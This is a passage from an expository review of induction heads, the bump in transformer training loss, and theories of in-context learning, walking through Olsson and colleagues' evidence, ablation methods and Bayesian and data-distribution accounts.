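# Induction heads, the bump in the training loss, and theories of in-context learning

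## In-context learning and the two-head copying circuit, as known by the end of 2021

In-context learning is the improvement in a language model's predictions that comes from material in its input, without any change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). For example, a model can predict an unfamiliar surname after seeing it earlier in a story, and can often translate an English word into French after seeing ten other words with their translations. An induction head is a small component that accounts for the simplest case by attending to an earlier occurrence of the current word and raising the probability of the word that followed it.

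Researchers at the AI company Anthropic described induction heads in December 2021. In March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues reported in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads form in the same short stretch of training in which models become much better at using their context, and that this stretch appears as a bump in the training loss. Much later research examines why in-context learning appears, why it tends to appear abruptly, and why it sometimes fades as training continues. Induction heads are still a standard example in the field. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, uses them as a case study in three chapters.

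### Prediction, loss and the parts of a transformer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its error is measured by the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, the unit of this loss, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61 nats. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats this over billions of tokens.

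The loss curve plots that average against the amount of training. By 2020 researchers had good reason to expect the curve to be smooth. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on web text and found that, after an initial transient, simple power laws fitted the learning curves at every size. When they plotted final loss against parameter count, models of different depths fell on one line, except for those with fewer than two layers and some of extreme shape.

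These models were transformers, the architecture behind GPT-3 and most language models since. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Each of a stack of layers then reads the current vector at a position and adds the result of its computation back to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. What an early layer adds stays available to every later layer unless some component removes it. The stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a single component usually reads and writes only a small part of them, so the stream can carry many signals at once. A final matrix converts the vector into one number per vocabulary token, the logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

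A standard layer has a multilayer perceptron, which works on each position separately, and several attention heads, which run in parallel and carry information from one position to another. For every position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, each a linear function of the residual stream there. The dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j gives a score, and softmax turns the scores for all j up to i into attention weights that sum to one. The head then sums the values, weighted by attention, and writes the result into the stream at position i.

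Elhage and colleagues regroup this arithmetic into two pieces. Write x_i for the stream at position i. Then

score(i, j) = x_i^T W_QK x_j

output(i) = Σ_j A(i, j) W_OV x_j

where A(i, j) is the attention weight, W_QK is the product of the query and key matrices, and W_OV the product of the output and value matrices. The query-key part settles where the head attends. The output-value part settles what the head moves once it attends there, and what effect that has on the prediction. Since the two use separate weights, one can study them separately, and the induction head is easiest to understand that way.

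### Two measurements under one name

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3, popularized the phrase "in-context learning". Its few-shot prompts contained worked examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, followed by an unfinished one for the model to complete. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3's accuracy was 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with as many examples as the setting allowed. The gap between these conditions often widened with model size. In this usage, in-context learning means few-shot learning, measured by accuracy on a named task.

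Brown and colleagues deliberately left open what the examples in the prompt do. The model might learn a new task from them, or it might recognise a task it had already met in training. TriviaQA makes the second explanation appealing, since the answers in the examples do not normally include the answer to the question being asked.

A few months earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had measured the loss at each position in the context on ordinary text, with no task in it. Later tokens were easier to predict than earlier ones, and the loss fell roughly as a power of the position. Some of this decline is expected in any sequence model, because later tokens have more context before them. It also depends on the type of data. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports a similar decline over the frames of a video but none over the pixels of an image, where the loss is highest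 at the first pixels and near the centre.

Olsson and colleagues later reduced the curve to a single number, the in-context learning score. It is the loss at the 50th token of a context minus the loss at the 500th, averaged over many texts, with the sign arranged so that a higher score means more benefit from context. If the two losses are 2.9 and 2.6 nats, the score is 0.3, and the geometric mean of the probability the model gives the right token is about 1.35 times as high at the later position. Because the score is a difference, it doesn't change when a model improves equally at both positions.

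A model can improve in one of these two senses of in-context learning without improving in the other. If a model becomes very good at repeating names, its loss late in a long document drops, because documents often repeat names, and its in-context learning score rises, but its trivia accuracy need not change. A model could also learn to infer three-digit addition from examples without visibly changing its average loss over web pages, where such sums are rare. Evidence that some component drives the score is therefore only weak evidence about few-shot learning, and a theory built on few-shot classification may explain little about the score.

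### What one layer of attention can do

Elhage and colleagues wanted models small enough to understand by reading their weights, so they trained transformers with at most two layers and removed the multilayer perceptrons, leaving only attention. The simplest of these models has no layers and can use only the current token, so the best it can do is learn a table of which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Learning these pair statistics is an example of in-weights learning, in which the answer comes from associations stored during training. Later experiments contrasted this with in-context learning.

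One attention layer adds what the paper calls skip-trigrams. A head at the current token B attends to some earlier token A and changes the probability that C comes next. Much of this is already copying. In a one-layer model, a test on the weights indicated that 10 of the 12 heads raised the probability of the tokens they attended to. Such a head attends to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, based on pair statistics from training, and makes them more likely.

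This arrangement causes a characteristic error because the query-key part handles A and B, the output-value part handles A and C, and no part handles all three together. If one head raises the probability of both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay", it must also raise that of "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors when they read through the weights.

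A more serious limit shows up with names. Compare two texts, and suppose for simplicity that every name is a single token:

- Maria Lopez met Pedro Chen. Maria
- Maria Chen met Pedro Lopez. Maria

A reader expects "Lopez" after the first text and "Chen" after the second. If we ignore position for now, the score that the final "Maria" gives to an earlier token in a one-layer attention-only model depends only on those two tokens. Both texts contain the same tokens, so the head computes the same weighted sum for both. The model therefore makes the same prediction regardless of which surname belongs to Maria.

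Information about position is of limited help. A head can use it to favour the token five places back, for example, which gives the right answer here but the wrong one if the sentence is a word longer. The model needs an attention score that depends on the token before the one it attends to. Olsson and colleagues point out that a single head cannot compute this on its own, because its score depends only on the source and the destination, and nothing at the position of "Lopez" records that "Maria" came just before.

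The need for two layers is a matter of efficiency in the standard design. A one-layer model of enormous width could in principle carry every token, labelled with its position, to the final position and use a large perceptron to identify the pairs there, but the resources required would grow with the length of the text. One layer is also enough in some special cases. Tokenisers often store " Ralph" with a leading space as one token but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". After "R", a one-layer head can attend to the earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph", because the attended token contains both halves of the pattern.

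### The induction circuit, step by step

With a second layer, the problem has a simple solution, which the two-layer models in the study learned. Chris Olah, who led the project, discovered the heads that implement it. In the first text, the model reaches the second "Maria" and must predict what comes next.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it. It copies the previous token's identity into the current position's residual stream, in dimensions separate from those that hold the current token's own identity. The stream at "Lopez" then encodes both "Lopez" and the token before it, "Maria". The head copies this information whether or not it will be useful later.

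In the second layer, the induction head forms its query at the final position from the current token, "Maria", and its keys from the dimensions the previous-token head wrote to. It therefore compares the current token with the *predecessor* of each earlier token.

| Position | Token | Predecessor written by the previous-token head | Matches the query "Maria"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maria | none (start of text) | no |
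| 2 | Lopez | Maria | yes |
| 3 | met | Lopez | no |
| 4 | Pedro | met | no |
| 5 | Chen | Pedro | no |
| 6 | . | Chen | no |
| 7 | Maria | . | no |

Only position 2 matches, so softmax sends most of the attention there. The output-value part of the induction head then reads the token at position 2, "Lopez", and writes a vector into the final position that raises the logit of "Lopez". In the second text, the same weights raise the logit of "Chen".

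Because each key describes the preceding token, the current "Maria" matches the position one place after the first "Maria", and the head copies the token there as its prediction. Without this shift, the head would match the first "Maria" itself and predict "Maria" again.

Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition: an earlier head's output enters the keys of a later head. An earlier head can also feed a later head's queries (Q-composition) or its values (V-composition). The first two change where the later head attends. V-composition changes only what it moves, and the result behaves like one combined head. In symbols, the useful part of the induction head's score is

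score(i, j) ≈ W(t_i, t_(j−1))

where t_i is the current token, t_(j−1) is the token before position j, and W is a matrix obtained by multiplying the embedding, the previous-token head's W_OV and the induction head's W_QK. Written out in full, W has one entry for each pair of tokens, about 2.5 billion for a vocabulary of 50,000. The model never stores it in that form. It needs only a pair of narrow matrices whose product is larger on the diagonal, where the two tokens are the same, than elsewhere. That single rule covers every name in the vocabulary, including pairs of names that never occurred together in training.

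The circuit differs from a table of pair statistics because it relies on an earlier occurrence of the current token. If there is none, the induction heads in these models attend to a special token at the start of the text and contribute almost nothing.

### How good a match has to be

Attention is a competition among positions, so the head needs a margin over all the others. Let the matching position score higher by b than each of the n − 1 remaining positions, and let those all score the same. Softmax then gives the match a share of

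e^b / (e^b + n − 1).

With n = 100 positions, the share of attention is 0.01 at b = 0, about 0.07 at b = 2, 0.36 at b = 4, 0.80 at b = 6 and 0.97 at b = 8. Raising the margin b from 0 to 2 adds six percentage points, while raising it from 4 to 6 adds 45. Longer contexts require a larger margin. Reaching half of the attention takes b = 4.6 among 100 positions and b = 9.0 among 8,192, the context length of the models that Olsson and colleagues trained.

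The effect on the loss also depends on the copying part. Suppose full attention to "Lopez" would raise its logit by 6, the increase is proportional to the attention, and "Lopez" had a probability of 0.01 without the head. With b = 2, the logit rises by 0.42, the probability becomes 0.015, and the loss on this token falls from 4.61 to 4.19 nats. With b = 8, the logit rises by 5.8, the probability becomes 0.77, and the loss falls to 0.26 nats.

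The margin b depends on both heads. If the previous-token head puts only half of its attention on the previous token, the signal in the keys is half as strong, and a margin of 8 shrinks to 4. The induction head's attention to the correct position then drops from 0.97 to 0.36, even though its own weights have not changed. Either head alone is nearly useless for this task, and several accounts of the sudden onset of in-context learning later used this fact.

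### Finding the heads: the prefix-matching score

Reading weights is practical only in very small models. For larger ones, Olsson and colleagues used a behavioural test. They generated a sequence of random tokens, repeated it, and recorded where each head attended. A head's prefix-matching score is its average attention, during the repetition, to the token that followed the current token's first occurrence.

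A miniature version uses the three tokens "blue seven oak", shown twice:

blue seven oak blue seven oak

At position 4 the current token is "blue", and the target is position 2, "seven". At position 5 the target is position 3, "oak". At position 6 the current token is "oak", and the target is position 4, because "blue" followed the first "oak". A head that gives these targets attention of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 has a prefix-matching score of 0.8, the average of the three. A previous-token head attends to positions 3, 4 and 5 and scores zero, even though the circuit depends on it. A head that spreads its attention evenly over everything up to the current position gives the targets 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, for a score of 0.21.

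That last figure is uncomfortably high, which is one reason to use longer sequences. Olsson and colleagues took 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, showed the sequence four times after a start token, and averaged over ten such trials. A head that spreads its attention evenly then gives any single position between 1% and 4% of it during the repeats. The randomness matters as much as the length, because in ordinary prose a head could find "Lopez" after "Maria" by relying on typical name pairs, which it can't do with random tokens.

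The score covers only the attention half of the behaviour. Under the 2022 definition, an induction head must also raise the logit of the token it attends to, which a separate copying score measures. This second requirement is useful because the larger models in that study contained a few heads that matched prefixes well but lowered the probability of the token they attended to.

### How firm the account was

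The evidence for the mechanism in the two-layer model is good. On random tokens repeated three times, which are very unlike the training data, the suspected heads attended where the theory predicts. The weights provide further evidence. If a matrix maps tokens onto themselves, its eigenvalues tend to be positive, and this held strongly for both the matching matrix and the copying matrix in every induction head. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that this second test is imperfect, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logit of some tokens that it supposedly copies.

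The original diagram of the circuit showed one previous-token head feeding a few induction heads, but a bug in the team's software had distorted its measurement of which heads compose with which. In the corrected diagram, the link to the previous-token head is as strong as before, but two of the induction heads also take input from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so they can match on more than one preceding token.

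An independent check by the research group Redwood Research supports this, as Adam Scherlis described in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. The group also trained two-layer attention-only models, then replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the increase in loss from removing the head this reversed. Perfect previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss difference. For the induction head, a rule that attends only to exact matches, and otherwise to the first token, recovered about 65%, and allowing matches on two preceding tokens added another 10%. The standard description of the previous-token head is therefore nearly complete, but even the extended rule leaves out roughly a quarter of the induction head's contribution.

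Induction heads are not always wired the same way. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different mechanism that produces the same behaviour. In this version, an earlier head attends to the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. This uses Q-composition and requires a model that adds position information to the residual stream. The prefix-matching score detects both versions, so it is convenient for surveying many models but doesn't show how a given head gets its result.

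The models that Elhage and colleagues had analyzed by the end of 2021 had no multilayer perceptrons, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. They wrote that large models also form many induction heads, which rely on the same link with a previous-token head, and that this mechanism appeared to be a central driver of in-context learning in models of all sizes, but they deferred the evidence to their next paper.

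## The bump in the loss curve and the case for induction heads (March 2022)

By the end of 2021, researchers at Anthropic could explain how a two-layer model copies "Lopez" after a second "Maria". In March 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in transformers of any size. Under this proposal, the heads in large models would go beyond literal copying. They would find an earlier token that resembles the current one and predict something that resembles whatever followed it.

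The project started when Chris Olah noticed a small bump in a plot of a two-layer model's training loss. He looked at which predictions had changed most across the bump and connected it to in-context learning. Catherine Olsson then led the collection of data on many more models. The team described its evidence as preliminary and indirect, and graded each part of it.

### The models

The team analyzed 34 decoder-only transformers, which predict each token from the tokens before it, with one training run per model. They saved and measured snapshots of each model as it trained. Most of the models belong to two groups, and the team could follow one group much more closely than the other.

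| | Small models | Full-scale models |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 1 to 6 | 4 to 40 |
| Size | fixed width of 768 dimensions | 13 million to 13 billion parameters |
| Multilayer perceptrons | one series with, one without | with |
| Snapshots per model | 200, evenly spaced | 14 or 15, mostly at doubling intervals |
| Heads removed one at a time | yes | no |

The team trained the small models for 10,000 steps on about 10 billion tokens of web text, books and other material, about a tenth of it Python code. It also trained a set of small models on books alone, and a few with a modified form of attention.

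For each snapshot, they ran the model on 10,000 texts of 512 tokens and recorded its loss on every token. They repeated this in the small models with one head removed at a time. A series of six small models has 252 heads in total, so covering every head at all 200 snapshots takes 50,400 runs for that series.

### What changes during the bump

In every model with at least two layers, the in-context learning score rose abruptly early in training. It was below 0.15 nats before about 2.5 billion tokens, reached roughly 0.4 nats by about 5 billion, and then stayed there. Before the rise, the probability the model assigned to the correct token was typically at most 1.16 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Afterward, it was about 1.5 times as high. Olsson and colleagues estimated that over 75% of the final score forms during this rise, though from the rounded figures here one can only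 calculate that it is at least about 63%.

The same window of training appears as a bump in the loss curve. A loss curve is normally convex, meaning that it flattens as it falls. If the loss drops by 0.30, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.05 nats over four equal intervals of training, each drop is smaller than the one before, so the curve is convex. If the drops are 0.30, 0.08, 0.15 and 0.05 instead, the curve is steeper in the third interval than in the second, which creates a bump even though the loss never rises. In these models, the window was the only place where the curve was not convex.

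The bump is easy to overlook, because in the large models the window covers only about 1–2% of training. It is still a large effect, because it is visible in a loss averaged over many thousands of tokens of every kind. An ability such as arithmetic could appear without visibly changing that average. The bump is also where the small models' loss curves first separate from that of the one-layer model, which has no bump. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this explains why one-layer models had not fitted the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues.

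Several other measurements change in the same window:

- Some heads' prefix-matching scores jump from near zero to high values. In the one-layer model, no head's score does.
- Before the window, the loss largely stops improving after about the 50th token of a text. Afterwards it continues to fall at later positions.
- The models' overall behaviour changes direction. To see this, the team took one token from each of the 10,000 texts and treated the list of losses as a single point in a space of 10,000 dimensions. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, to draw each model's path through training in two dimensions. The paths turn sharply in the window, except for the one-layer model's.
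- The order of the models by speed of learning reverses. If one ranks them by how fast their loss falls per logarithmic unit of training, the ranking by size flips around the window. The paper is inconsistent about whether the large or the small models are faster at first.

The team chose the window using the slope of the in-context learning score, so the score was bound to rise steeply inside it. The other changes could have happened outside the window.

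Changes in individual predictions suggest that the model learned to copy. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's losses on the opening of the first Harry Potter book at the start and the end of the window. Most of the changes were on repeated text. The model became much better at predicting "leys", the last of the four tokens in "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs" and the model now predicted it again. An induction head would produce this error. Olsson and colleagues call this example an anecdote, and they used the ablation data to make the comparison more systematically.

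### Six arguments and their grades

All of this shows that several things happen at once. To argue that induction heads cause the rise in the score, Olsson and colleagues set out six arguments and graded each for three classes of model. They also separated a modest claim, that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning, from the claim that they contribute the majority of it. These are the grades for the majority claim:

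| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with perceptrons | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heads and the score appear together | medium, correlational | medium, correlational | medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | medium, interventional | medium, interventional | weak, interventional |
| Removing the heads lowers the score | strong, causal | medium, causal | not tested |
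| The same heads perform abstract tasks | none | none | plausibility |
| The weights explain the behaviour | weak, mechanistic | none | none |
| Small and large models look alike | none | none | analogy |

Two rows are stronger for the modest claim. The ablations count as strong evidence in both classes of small model, and the reading of the weights counts as strong evidence in small models and medium in large ones. The team rated the overall case for the majority claim as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but only medium and correlational in large models. The answer to the title question of how large language models learn in context therefore depends mostly on the weakest evidence.

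### Giving one layer the means to form an induction head

The absence of the jump in one-layer models fits the theory, because the induction circuit needs two layers. But one-layer models differ from deeper ones in many ways. The team therefore changed the architecture so that a single layer could do the job. They called the change a "smeared key". In every head, it replaces the key at position j with a mixture of that key and the one before it:

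new k_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Here α is a learned number, one per head, and the logistic function σ turns it into a weight between 0 and 1. The first token keeps its ordinary key. If σ(α) is 1, the head behaves like a standard one. If it is close to 0, the key at "Lopez" is almost entirely the key of "Maria", so a query for "Maria" matches "Lopez" directly. The values don't change, so the head still copies "Lopez". This one number per head therefore replaces a previous-token head.

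One-layer models with smeared keys went through the phase change and gained the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack. In two-layer models with smeared keys, the change came earlier than in ordinary two-layer models trained the same way. The team wrote that the change also came earlier in larger models, but they presented smeared-key models with only one and two layers.

Barez and colleagues point out that removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model depends on it, not that in-context learning arose because the head formed. The smeared-key experiment addresses this second question by changing whether and when the heads can form, and the in-context learning score changes accordingly.

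However, the intervention makes the preceding token available to every head for any purpose, not just induction. A head could use it to attend to words that follow "the", for example. The result therefore shows that this information is sufficient for the jump, and induction is the most obvious use for it. Olsson and colleagues also claim only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for the large gain, and accept that bigger models may have other mechanisms as well, or may change mechanisms later in training.

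### Removing heads one at a time

For the models they cover, the ablations are the strongest evidence. The team set one head's output to zero and measured the change in the in-context learning score. In the version they mainly reported, they ran the intact model and recorded where every head attended, then ran it again without that head while keeping all attention fixed at the recorded values.

Because the test keeps the induction head's attention fixed, the head still attends to the correct position when a previous-token head is removed. The test therefore attributes almost all of the circuit's effect to the induction head, even though the circuit could not work without the previous-token head.

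In the small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. This result is easy to interpret because, apart from a rescaling, the models' logits are a sum of one term for each head and one term that depends only on the current token. That last term carries no information about the earlier context, so any benefit from context must come through the heads.

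Removing most of the other heads raised the score, probably because the model can predict some tokens either from ordinary associations or by copying from the context. When the ablation damages the model's use of ordinary associations, copying accounts for more of the successful predictions. Copying helps more at the 500th token than at the 50th, so the difference between the two losses, and therefore the score, can grow even when the model gets worse.

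The team also checked whether removing induction heads undoes the phase change. They subtracted the 10,000 token losses at the start of the window from those at the end, which gives the direction in which the model's behaviour had moved. They compared this direction with the change that each ablation caused. For induction heads the two pointed in opposite directions, so removing such a head partly reversed what the model had learned in the window.

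The same measurements are harder to interpret in models with multilayer perceptrons. Removing a head can disturb the neurons in a later perceptron even if the head had no meaningful role. Conversely, a perceptron may use two heads but work reasonably well with either, so neither looks important when removed alone. The team also found exceptions it could not explain. In the six-layer model with perceptrons, removing one induction head had the opposite effect on the score from removing the others. In the six-layer attention-only model, a head that was not an induction head developed late in training, and removing it also had an effect resembling a reversal of the phase change.

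A later test on public models also gave mixed results. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) measured how well models completed copied sequences, the task where an induction head should matter most. The single strongest induction head was significantly more important than randomly chosen heads in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. All eight models had heads with prefix-matching scores of at least 0.87, so the GPT-2 models did not lack induction heads. Their weak results could be due to several heads doing the same job.

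The team ran no ablations on the full-scale models, mainly because of the compute required. Larger models have more heads, and each test run takes more compute, so they estimated that the compute for a full set grows as the number of parameters to the power of 1.33. Going from 13 million to 13 billion parameters would take about 10,000 times as much.

### Heads that translate and match patterns

For large models, Olsson and colleagues looked for heads that pass the test for induction heads on random tokens and also do something more abstract. They presented three from their 13-billion-parameter model. One copies repeated text literally, and the other two are more surprising.

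The translation head works on a sentence that appears in English, then French, then German. As the model produces each word of a translation, the head attends to the word in the earlier version that should come next. Word order differs between the languages, so its attention jumps back and forth within the sentence. On random tokens, its prefix-matching score is high, at 0.85, but its copying score is only 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1. It does not always directly raise the probability of the correct word, and the team guessed that later layers process its output further.

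The pattern-matching head handles an invented classification task. Each line has two words and a label: 0 for a month and an animal, 1 for a month and a fruit, 2 for a colour and an animal, 3 for a colour and a fruit. After "April rabbit:", a useful head would attend to an earlier line with another month and another animal, even if no word matches. This head put about 65% of its attention on lines of the right category. The four categories are equally common, so a head that spread its attention evenly over the earlier lines would put about 25% on the right one.

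These cases make the broader hypothesis more believable because they show that one head can do both literal and abstract matching. They provide little evidence of how common such heads are, since the team selected them as examples. No one removed the translation head to see whether the model's translations got worse. Although these heads do both kinds of matching, *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) later identified token induction heads and concept induction heads as two groups and followed each through training.

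### From readable weights to large models

The argument from reverse engineering starts with how the circuit works. An induction head searches for an earlier match, which should work better when there is more text to search, so the head should lower the loss more at later positions. Anyone who accepts the analysis of the weights can therefore predict, without running the model, that induction heads raise the in-context learning score.

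It is harder to derive how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning. In two-layer attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues could find no other plausible candidate. Simple copying heads don't explain the sudden improvement in in-context learning, because one-layer models also have them and never show it. In models with multilayer perceptrons, the team could not yet reverse-engineer the heads. They conjectured that heads that match more abstract patterns use the same matching operation on richer inputs. If earlier layers represent an English word and its French equivalent in a similar way, the same operation could match them across languages.

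The final argument is that the large models resemble the small ones in almost every measurement. They also go through a phase change, form induction heads, and follow similar paths in the plot of token losses. Their scores before and after the phase change are about the same as those of the small models. The team asked why there was no visible sign of a switch if large models relied on some other mechanism.

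One measurement, the layer where induction heads form, does differ with model size. In the small attention-only models, they form in the last layer, where their output goes straight to the prediction. In the models with 24 and 40 layers, most form in the first half of the network, so many later layers can transform or combine their output. This leaves much more room for mechanisms in which induction heads are only one part. It weakens the claim that nothing visible changes with size, though it doesn't contradict the extrapolation.

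### Other explanations for the timing

Olsson and colleagues discussed several reasons why the heads and the score might appear together without one causing the other. Some of these have since become less of a concern.

Each model was trained only once, so there was no way to detect a coincidence in a single run. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide independent evidence in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They trained a two-layer attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters on different data. Previous-token heads strengthened first. Induction heads followed between steps 8,500 and 17,000, as in-context learning improved. Training runs from other random starting points went through similar stages.

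All models trained on a given dataset also saw the same examples in the same order, so an unusual batch of text that triggered the change would have done so at the same point in every model. The small models trained only on books went through the same change, which makes this explanation unlikely. The shared timing across model sizes is less impressive, though, because the models also had the same context length and, until about 2 billion tokens, nearly the same number of tokens per training step. According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), when induction heads form varies with both of these settings.

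The learning rate is a more complicated case. Training usually begins with a warm-up, in which the size of the weight adjustments gradually increases. For the small models, the warm-up lasted for the first 1.5 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues wrote that the phase change does not appear to match any scheduled change in training. But they put the small models' phase change at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, which overlaps with the warm-up and is earlier than the general window of 2.5 to 5 billion. The smeared-key experiment is the best evidence that the warm-up was not enough on its own to cause the jump. Ordinary and smeared one-layer models had the same schedule and data, and only the smeared ones made the jump. The warm-up could still have affected when the jump happened.

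In the full-scale models, the snapshots are too far apart to establish close timing. Any two changes between neighbouring snapshots look simultaneous, even if one came a billion tokens before the other. One snapshot falls at 2.15 billion tokens, just before the window. For the four smaller models, the next two are at about 4.3 billion and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one lies inside the window. The two largest models processed more tokens per step from 2.15 billion onward, so their next snapshot came later than the smaller models' did.

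The rival explanation that Olsson and colleagues took most seriously is that the phase change may be the point at which a model first learns composition, the use of one head's output by another head in a later layer. Induction heads would then form alongside many other combinations of heads, and all of them together would raise the score. Small attention-only models have little capacity for other combinations, and the ablations in those models leave little for them to explain. A 40-layer model, however, has 1,600 heads. Above some size, other combinations could contribute more than induction heads do, and the correlation between induction heads and the score would look the same. Only ablations or similar interventions in large models could separate the two explanations.

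Even if induction heads explain the jump, they may not explain in-context learning in the finished model. The score stays at about 0.4 nats, but the mechanism behind it could change. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) identified induction heads at ten points in the training of three models with about a billion active parameters each. Of all the induction heads present either when the circuit formed or at the end of training, only 29–33% were present at both points. Some early heads had faded and others had appeared later. Olsson and colleagues considered their case stronger for the moment of the phase change than for the end of training.

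### A score that does not grow with the model

The most puzzling result is that all models that have gone through the phase change end with nearly the same score. A two-layer model and a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters both reach about 0.4 nats, although one would expect the larger model to make better use of its context.

The similarity between models does not depend on choosing the 50th and 500th tokens. The differences between models also remained small when the team compared the loss at the last token of the full 8,192-token context with the loss at many other positions. Around the 100th token, small models even improved slightly faster than large ones.

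Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text. A lead of equal size at the 50th and 500th tokens cancels out of the score. A fixed reduction in loss may also be harder to achieve when the loss is already low, since the easy predictions are already correct, so a large model's 0.4 nats could reflect more sophisticated learning from context. The same reasoning applies within a single training run, where the loss at the 50th token continues to fall after the phase change and the loss at the 500th has to fall equally fast for the score to stay level. Olsson and colleagues could not explain why the greater capacity and the greater difficulty should balance so closely.

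The flat score is also evidence that this measure differs from few-shot learning. GPT-3's benefit from worked examples often grew with model size, but the score does not, so it must largely miss whatever larger models do better with examples. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2026) later separated the two directly in experiments. Models with a weaker incentive to copy still learned tasks whose answers were not in the prompt, and they did so without the characteristic phase change.

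## Explanations of in-context learning that did not start from the circuit (2021–2023)

Olsson and colleagues started from induction heads and asked how much of in-context learning these heads could explain. Other groups set out to explain the few-shot learning that GPT-3 had shown in 2020. They asked why next-token prediction produces it at all, what training data it needs, and what procedure a model applies to the examples in its prompt. Most of this work made little use of induction heads.

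### Inferring which task the prompt is about

Few-shot prompts differ from ordinary text. A biography might give a person's name, nationality and occupation in turn, but it would rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", as a list of examples does. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, tried to explain why such prompts work anyway. They assumed that each training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", that shapes all of its text. A model that predicts the document well must infer the concept from the text so far, and the same inference then works on a prompt. For a finite set of concepts c, the ideal prediction is an average:

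p(output | prompt) = Σ_c p(output | c, prompt) p(c | prompt)

Suppose there are only two concepts, one in which a nationality follows each name and one in which an occupation does. The occupation concept starts with a probability of 0.8, but each example such as "Albert Einstein was German" is four times as likely under the nationality concept. The prompt ends with "Marie Curie was", and "Polish" has a probability of 0.9 under the nationality concept and 0.05 under the occupation concept.

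| Examples in the prompt | Probability of the nationality concept | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

Here, each example divides the wrong concept's weight relative to the right one by four. In general, this relative weight is exp(n·r), where n is the number of examples and r is the average log-likelihood ratio of the wrong concept to the right one per example. Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, the prediction becomes the best possible if each example reveals more about the concept than the unnatural jumps between examples obscure. Longer examples make this condition easier to meet, and both the inputs and the answers help reveal the concept.

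The proof concerns a model that has learned the training distribution perfectly, so it leaves open how a network would do the calculation. To test the idea on real networks, the team generated about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training data had only one concept. It also failed when the prompts came from five new concepts, since the models had learned to choose among known tasks.

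LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network without attention heads, did better than transformers. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, the LSTM reached 95.8% accuracy and the largest transformer 84.7%. Induction heads therefore can't be necessary for this kind of in-context learning. They aren't part of the paper's motivation or analysis, and the paper came out a month before Elhage and colleagues described them.

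The Bayesian view is still in use. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, also treat the training data as a mixture of tasks. They separate two sources of error. A model may pick the wrong task from the prompt, or it may have learned too little from a limited training set to do well on new tasks and sequences. Xie and colleagues analyzed the first. They assumed perfect learning, which eliminates the second.

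### Training data that favour the context

In ordinary supervised training, items recur often and keep their labels, so a model can store the answers in its weights. In training designed for few-shot learning, the labels or the items are new in every sequence, so the model must use the context. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) suspected that natural language lies between the two. Most words are rare, but a rare word that has occurred in a text is likely to occur there again.

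They tested this with Omniglot, a dataset of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. A training sequence contained eight images, each followed by its label, and then a query image whose label the model had to predict. Each character normally kept the same label throughout training. In "bursty" sequences, the query's character appeared three times among the eight images, so the model could either find the label in the context or recall it from its weights. A second character also appeared three times, which stopped the model from choosing the most common label. In the other sequences, the characters were chosen at random.

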